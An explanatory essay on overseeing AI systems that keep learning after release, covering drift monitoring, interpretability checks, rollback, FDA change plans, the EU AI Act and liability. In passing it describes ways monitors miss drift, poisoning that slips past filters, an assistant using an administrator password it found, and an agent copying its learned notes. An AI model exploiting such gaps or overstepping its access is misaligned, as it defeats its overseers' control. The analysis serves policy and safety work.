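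But a filter that catches a fixed share of harmful answers lets more through as the assistant gets worse. If it stops 95% of them, about 1 in 2,000 harmful requests gets a harmful answer at release, and 15 in 2,000 do after the month in the example. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that developers tune these filters on the released version, so the filters may miss new kinds of bad behaviour or flag things the system has learned to do properly. They still recommend filters for features that learning doesn't affect, such as toxic language. A filter would also have trouble catching the page that exposed customers' uploads, because the code looked ordinary and worked.

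Another objection is that frozen models surprise their makers too. OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release and still missed its tendency to flatter users. Pre-release tests therefore guarantee less than the contrast with self-learning systems suggests. But a fault in a frozen model doesn't change, so other testers can reproduce it and build on what is already known about the model.

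Frozen weights also make some forecasts possible. Barez and colleagues describe a method that estimates how often a model will do something rare and harmful by extrapolating from a small sample of requests to as many as 1,000 times more requests. This works because the same model will answer the later requests. If the model has learned in the meantime, the sample was taken from a different system than the one answering them.

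Companies can retest a narrow system after every update. If a program only reads chest scans, its maker can keep several thousand scans with known diagnoses and run them all each time. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this approach for systems with well-defined tasks, and cite a proposal to test medical devices this way while they learn. They think it fails for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user, because there are too many tasks and too many copies. Cursor's Composer falls between these cases because it does many kinds of programming but all users share one model, so Cursor can test each checkpoint. Forecasting is most needed for personal assistants that do many kinds of work and each learn from one user.

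### Whether interpretability could track the changes

In his Oxford AIGI essay, Barez suggests that interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, could check whether the parts responsible for refusing are still intact. If 50 features produce refusals, a program could examine those 50 after every update instead of trying thousands of requests. It might also detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. But he acknowledges that existing methods rely on the model staying the same.

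A simple version of such a check uses a refusal direction. At a given point in the network, a model's activity is a long list of numbers, *h*. Researchers average it over requests the model refuses and over similar requests it answers, then subtract:

*r* = average *h* when refusing − average *h* when complying.

For a new request, researchers multiply each number in *h*, the model's activity, by the matching number in *r*, the refusal direction, and add up the results. A high total means that the activity points towards refusal. Researchers have also changed a model's refusals by strengthening or weakening its activity along *r*, so the direction affects refusals as well as correlating with them.

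After an update, however, the model may represent refusal by a different direction. If the direction has rotated by 60 degrees, the old check gives half its former reading even though the model refuses as reliably as before. The check can also give a normal reading when the model refuses less reliably, because later parts of the network may have stopped acting on the signal. The company could calculate a new direction after each update, but it would have to test the model's behaviour again to find requests that it still refuses.

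The survey by Barez and colleagues, published ten months after the essay, shows how common this problem is. Tools trained on one checkpoint work less well on another. The parts of a network that carry out a task can change while the network keeps performing it. When two versions are compared, a feature that looks new is sometimes an old one that the model now represents differently. Much of this evidence comes from models' original training, which changes the weights far more than a few hours of customer feedback would, so the tools may keep working for longer in a deployed system.

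Some evidence suggests that developers could get early warning of what a model will learn. In small models learning arithmetic, researchers found that the mechanism behind the correct method developed gradually, well before the models' answers improved. But they studied the finished mechanism first, then looked for it in earlier checkpoints. According to the survey, nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective in this way. A company monitoring a live system would have to recognise a dangerous mechanism before anyone had seen its finished form.

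The most useful tools for now may be persona vectors, which are directions associated with traits such as flattery or malice. Barez and colleagues report that changes in a model's personality during training correlate strongly with movement along these vectors. Researchers can also use them to identify training examples likely to strengthen a trait, so a company could screen a day's conversations before the model learned from them. Screening would help only with traits that someone had thought to look for, and few people would have looked for goblins.

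If a system stores what it learns as notes, testers can find out what an entry does without looking inside the model. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) freezes an agent's memory, removes one entry and compares the agent's performance on later tasks with and without it, repeating each comparison five times. This can identify a single harmful lesson, but testing every entry in a memory of 300 would take 1,500 paired comparisons. The method would also tend to miss a decline caused by the combined effect of many individually harmless entries, like the one Zhao and colleagues found.

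## How developers and regulators limit learning after release

Developers still can't reliably predict what a system will learn, so they have to limit what it can learn or undo the damage afterwards. US and EU rules already address part of this problem by covering medical devices and other high-risk products that keep learning after sale.

### Testing updates and undoing them

A company can hold back each update until it passes a set of tests, as Cursor does with each new checkpoint. This catches a sudden drop in skill or in refusals before users encounter it. Testing takes computing time and delays each update, and it misses faults nobody thought to test for. A company that compares each version only with the previous one will also miss a slow decline, as in the example of the 144 updates.

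The tests should cover more than usefulness. Chen and colleagues describe a self-updating agent as a loop that proposes several updates, scores how useful each looks, and keeps one or none. They want a separate check on whether the update is allowed to take effect. Suppose an assistant finishes a job faster by using an administrator's password it found in a file. The update "use that password" would score well for usefulness, and only the separate check would stop it. But that check covers only the rules someone thought to include.

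Developers can fix faults that the tests missed by rolling back, or restoring an earlier version. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o. Rollback has a bigger downside when a system updates constantly, because it also removes useful learning. If an assistant picks up a fault at its 40th update and the company notices at the 144th, going back to version 39 discards 105 updates. The company could recover most of that learning by retraining on the records used for those updates, without the harmful ones, but only if it kept the records and can tell which were harmful. In his Oxford AIGI essay, Fazl Barez suggests requiring detailed logs of what a model learned in use. Such logs could contain a lot of private conversation, which would create a privacy risk.

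### Staying close to the tested version

Barez also suggests requiring a system to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined, and to be evaluated again if it drifts too far. This would address slow decline, but someone has to decide how to measure the distance. Counting changes to the weights would not work well, since training just 13 numbers was enough to raise a model's maths scores.

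It makes more sense to compare behaviour. A common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, uses the probabilities that two versions give to each possible answer *y*:

*D* = Σ *p*(*y*) × ln[*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)]

Here *p* is the new version's probability and *q* the tested version's. The result is zero if the two versions behave identically.

Averaging the divergence over all requests can hide a large change in how the assistant handles rare, harmful ones. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and the tested version refuses 99% of those. If the new version refuses only 1%, the divergence on harmful requests is 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5, but the average over all requests is just 0.0045. If refusals instead stay the same but the share of answers that open with a greeting falls from 50% to 10%, the average is about 0.37, roughly 80 times higher. A limit on the average that allowed the change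 in greetings would therefore also allow the loss of nearly all refusals. The company would need a separate, tighter limit for harmful requests, and would have to know in advance which kinds of request to include.

A tight limit also blocks useful learning. For example, an assistant that must answer exactly as it did in testing can never switch to a new payments library. Researchers have proposed a more flexible design that runs the tested model alongside the learning one and switches to the tested model whenever the learning one strays too far during a task, but the company would have to pay to run both.

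### Storing what the system learns as text

If a system stores what it learns as plain-language notes, people can inspect and delete them, which is much harder with changes to the weights. But notes take up space in the context window and may not be enough for the hardest research. Zhao and colleagues found that they can also weaken safeguards, even when each note is harmless on its own.

Some text memories are harder to oversee than others. If the software finds notes by searching numerical vectors, an overseer may not be able to tell why it loaded one note and ignored another. A model may also act on a note without mentioning it in its reasoning. Oversight is easiest when a person can see which notes the software loaded for a task and edit or remove any of them.

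Text is easy to copy for the same reasons it is easy to inspect. Three hundred notes of 100 words each take up about 180 kilobytes, small enough to email, while a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A thief, a departing employee or the agent itself could take everything the system has learned in use without copying the weights. The notes would also work with another company's model, whereas a change to the weights generally works only in the model it was made for. Copies also make deletion harder. A company can reduce the risk of unauthorized copying by restricting which programs may read the notes and recording every time one does.

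### Fixed parts, filters and character training

Barez also suggests separating the stable parts of a system, which produce its safe behaviour, from the parts that learn. An adapter on a frozen model is a simple version of this, but while attached it can alter the computation that produces refusals. Freezing all the weights isn't enough either, because refusals weakened in Shao and colleagues' memory experiment even though the weights never changed.

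Keeping part of a system fixed gives more protection when that part makes the final decision. For example, a separate program could decide whether an assistant may delete files or send money, and its rules would stay the same whatever the assistant learned. But the fixed part can't learn from its mistakes.

Filters on what a system may learn are meant to stop poisoning and feedback gaming, but the results so far are discouraging. The scanner that Lin and colleagues tested let nearly every attack through, and Williams and colleagues' filter still allowed subtler manipulation. Strict filters also block useful learning, since an assistant that learns nothing from conversations about software flaws will be less useful to the people who repair them. Filters would probably be more dependable if they let a system learn only a few listed things, such as product names and preferred formats.

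Repeating character training after each round of learning is meant to keep a system's values from drifting, but the evidence that it works is mixed. A short round of safety training recovered most of the safe answers that one of Shao and colleagues' models had lost, but adding safe examples to every round did little in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Repeated training also takes computing time and may erase some of what the system has just learned. Neither experiment tested months of alternating between work and character training.

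### Changes approved in advance

A US manufacturer usually needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device. A law enacted in December 2022 created an exception for changes that the FDA has already authorised in a "predetermined change control plan". The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan for an AI device contain:

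- a description of each planned change;
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing it;
- an assessment of its benefits and risks.

In the December 2024 edition, the FDA explained that a plan can cover automatic software updates, which may differ from one hospital to another. It suggested setting boundaries for them and recommended testing each new version against both the last modified version and the original device, which would reveal a slow decline. The manufacturer should commit to not releasing a change that fails testing if the manufacturer can't resolve the cause, and no planned change may take the device outside its intended use.

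One of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that monitors signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software to reduce false alarms. The retrained version's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must not fall more than a set margin below that of the original device.

The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original version detects 95% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points, which makes 93% the minimum. The retrained version gives significantly fewer false alarms and detects 945 of 1,000 emergencies. Its true detection rate probably lies between 93.1% and 95.9%, at the 95% confidence level. That whole range is above the minimum, so the manufacturer can release the update without applying again. If it had tested only 300 emergencies and detected about the same share,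 the range would start at 91.9% and the update would fail.

In the disallowed case, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins, which the original could not do. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to make a new submission even though the update seems to be an improvement. In another example, a manufacturer of ventilator software makes a change that its plan lists, but also needs a new submission because it judges the results against a reference standard other than the one in the plan. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), departing from an authorised plan may make a device "adulterated" or "misbranded", which are legal terms for products that a company may not sell.

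Like the alarm software in the FDA's example, a coding assistant that learns to attack programs while learning to repair them gains an ability that nobody planned. But the alarm software's manufacturer notices the new ability and wants to advertise it, whereas the coding assistant's users might discover its new skill before the company did, and the company would not want to advertise it.

Developers and regulators also have little experience using these plans for devices that keep learning. In late 2024, the FDA official Jessica Paulsen said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported.

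### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", as quoted in Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*. The word "may" means that a system can count as AI under the Act whether or not it keeps learning. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and in medical devices.

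Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. In such a loop, a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a hiring tool that rejects everyone from one district gets no data on how well those applicants would have worked, so further training may strengthen the bias.

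Under Article 43, such a system needs a new conformity assessment, the check it must pass before sale, when it undergoes a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that this means a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The think-tank paper is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

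Under the EU AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the July 2026 amendments kept this exception. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must have assessed the changes during the conformity assessment.

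Those amendments also postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. There is therefore no record yet of how the exception for learning systems works in practice.

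One weakness is that, for hiring tools and most other listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body, so it both sets the limits on future learning and decides whether they are safe. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition avoids repeated assessments but requires the provider to prove more at the start.

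The boundary is also unclear for ordinary updates. CERRE imagines a retailer that regularly retrains its hiring tool on the latest 12 months of applications. The data are the same kind as before, but the tool's accuracy may shift between demographic groups. CERRE recommends that regulators publish lists of changes that do and don't count, as they already do for medical software.

CERRE's hospital example shows another gap, in which two systems could become less safe in combination even though each maker follows its own plan. One system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that score to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The first system's maker releases an update, allowed by its plan, that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. Because the second system was calibrated to the old scores, its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has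 changed it.

### General-purpose models and the triggers for new tests

Most chatbots are not legally high-risk systems, so they have no conformity assessment as a starting point. A company that builds a tool on a general model to filter job applications becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE finds it less clear what happens if staff use a general assistant to summarise applications. Learning could make this even less clear, because an assistant that learned which summaries led to interviews might begin to favour certain applicants without anyone having decided to use it for selection.

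Some rules instead single out general-purpose models by how much computation their training used. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, cites the AI Act and California's SB 53 as examples, and warns that such measures become less reliable if models gain abilities in use. Simple arithmetic supports him. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights that learned from a billion tokens a day would use about 2.2 × 10²³ calculations in a year. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A model that started at half that level would take about 23 years to reach it, however much its behaviour had changed by then.

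The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is better suited to gradual change. Companies that sign it agree to update their report on a model's risks if its capabilities change materially, including through further training. They also agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Earlier versions of developers' safety frameworks used both computing power and time to decide when to repeat tests. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which adjusts computing power for better training methods, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for them after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. Gradual learning would eventually reach the time limits,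 but at its fastest pace Cursor could make about 876 updates in six months. Companies can also drop such promises when they revise their frameworks.

A trigger based on material change has a different problem, because someone has to test the system to find out whether it has changed enough to need testing. A company could solve this by running a short test on every update and a thorough one after a fixed number of updates, or sooner if the short tests showed that the system had drifted too far from the original. Barez suggests that evaluators also report how long their results should remain valid.

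### Who is responsible for what a customer teaches it

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent who uses it every day then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients.

Each of the three has some reason not to be held responsible. The agent caused the change but probably knows the least about how to detect it. The software company chose to bring the model into an industry with particular risks, but did not teach it to discriminate. The developer has the most expertise, but Wilf-Townsend argues that it loses some control when the model learns in use. He leaves open who should pay. He thinks there is a strong case for holding users responsible if they deliberately alter a model to break the law, though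 such users may be hard to find or unable to pay.

A partner at the law firm Trilegal, writing in Mint, compares AI developers to electricity companies, whose liability ends at the customer's meter. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive further learning, but would then not be liable for what customers train the model to do. Customers who deploy systems that keep learning would be strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any resulting harm even if they had taken precautions. In one example, a law firm's model learns from every opinion and correction until it is exceptionally good at finding loopholes that criminals could exploit.

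Strict liability would make customers more careful, and they do choose the work that the system learns from. But the comparison with electricity is weak, because a power company doesn't design its customers' appliances, whereas an AI developer designs the update rule that determines what its model learns from each correction. The developer may also run the model on its own computers, where it could test and reverse updates, neither of which the insurance agent can do.

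It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to what each party could control. The developer would be responsible for the update rule, for safeguards that wear off under normal use, and for not providing a way to reverse changes. The customer would be responsible for what it chose to teach the model and for ignoring warning signs in its own field. If the customer ran the model on its own computers and switched off the developer's limits, it would be mostly responsible.

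To apply such a rule, a court would need to know when the fault arose. In the insurance case, investigators could give the same set of applications to the developer's original model, the software company's version and the agent's current copy. If only the agent's copy discriminated, the cause would almost certainly be something it learned in use. They could run this comparison only if someone had saved all three versions.

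### Special rules or ordinary duties

Many companies already have legal duties to monitor their products and correct faults, regardless of how the faults arose. The GPT-4o episode involved an ordinary release, so a rule limited to continuous learning would not have covered it. A broad rule could be just as poorly targeted, because it might require expensive tests for every chatbot that remembers minor details about its users. Wilf-Townsend also acknowledges that robust continual learning may never arrive, or may turn out to be harmless.

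However, ordinary duties usually take effect when a company changes its product or someone notices a fault. A system that learns from its users can change without a new release, and its faults may stay hidden for months. Continuous monitoring would help, but Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring each user's copy could threaten privacy.

The existing rules for learning systems mainly make updates easier. In the US, an approved plan spares a manufacturer from seeking new permission for each significant change it covers to a device, and the exception in the AI Act spares companies repeated assessments. In return, companies have to describe the changes in advance and keep to what they described. General assistants have no similar arrangement, because most of their updates need no permission.

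Developers' ordinary duties seem sufficient when a system learns only by keeping readable notes that affect one user, provided that user can inspect and delete them. The case for special rules is stronger when a system shares lessons between customers or changes its weights without a test before each release. Regulators couldn't practically list every permitted change to a general assistant, but they could require fixed limits on a few dangerous abilities, such as writing malware, along with regular comparisons to the original version and saved checkpoints that developers can restore.
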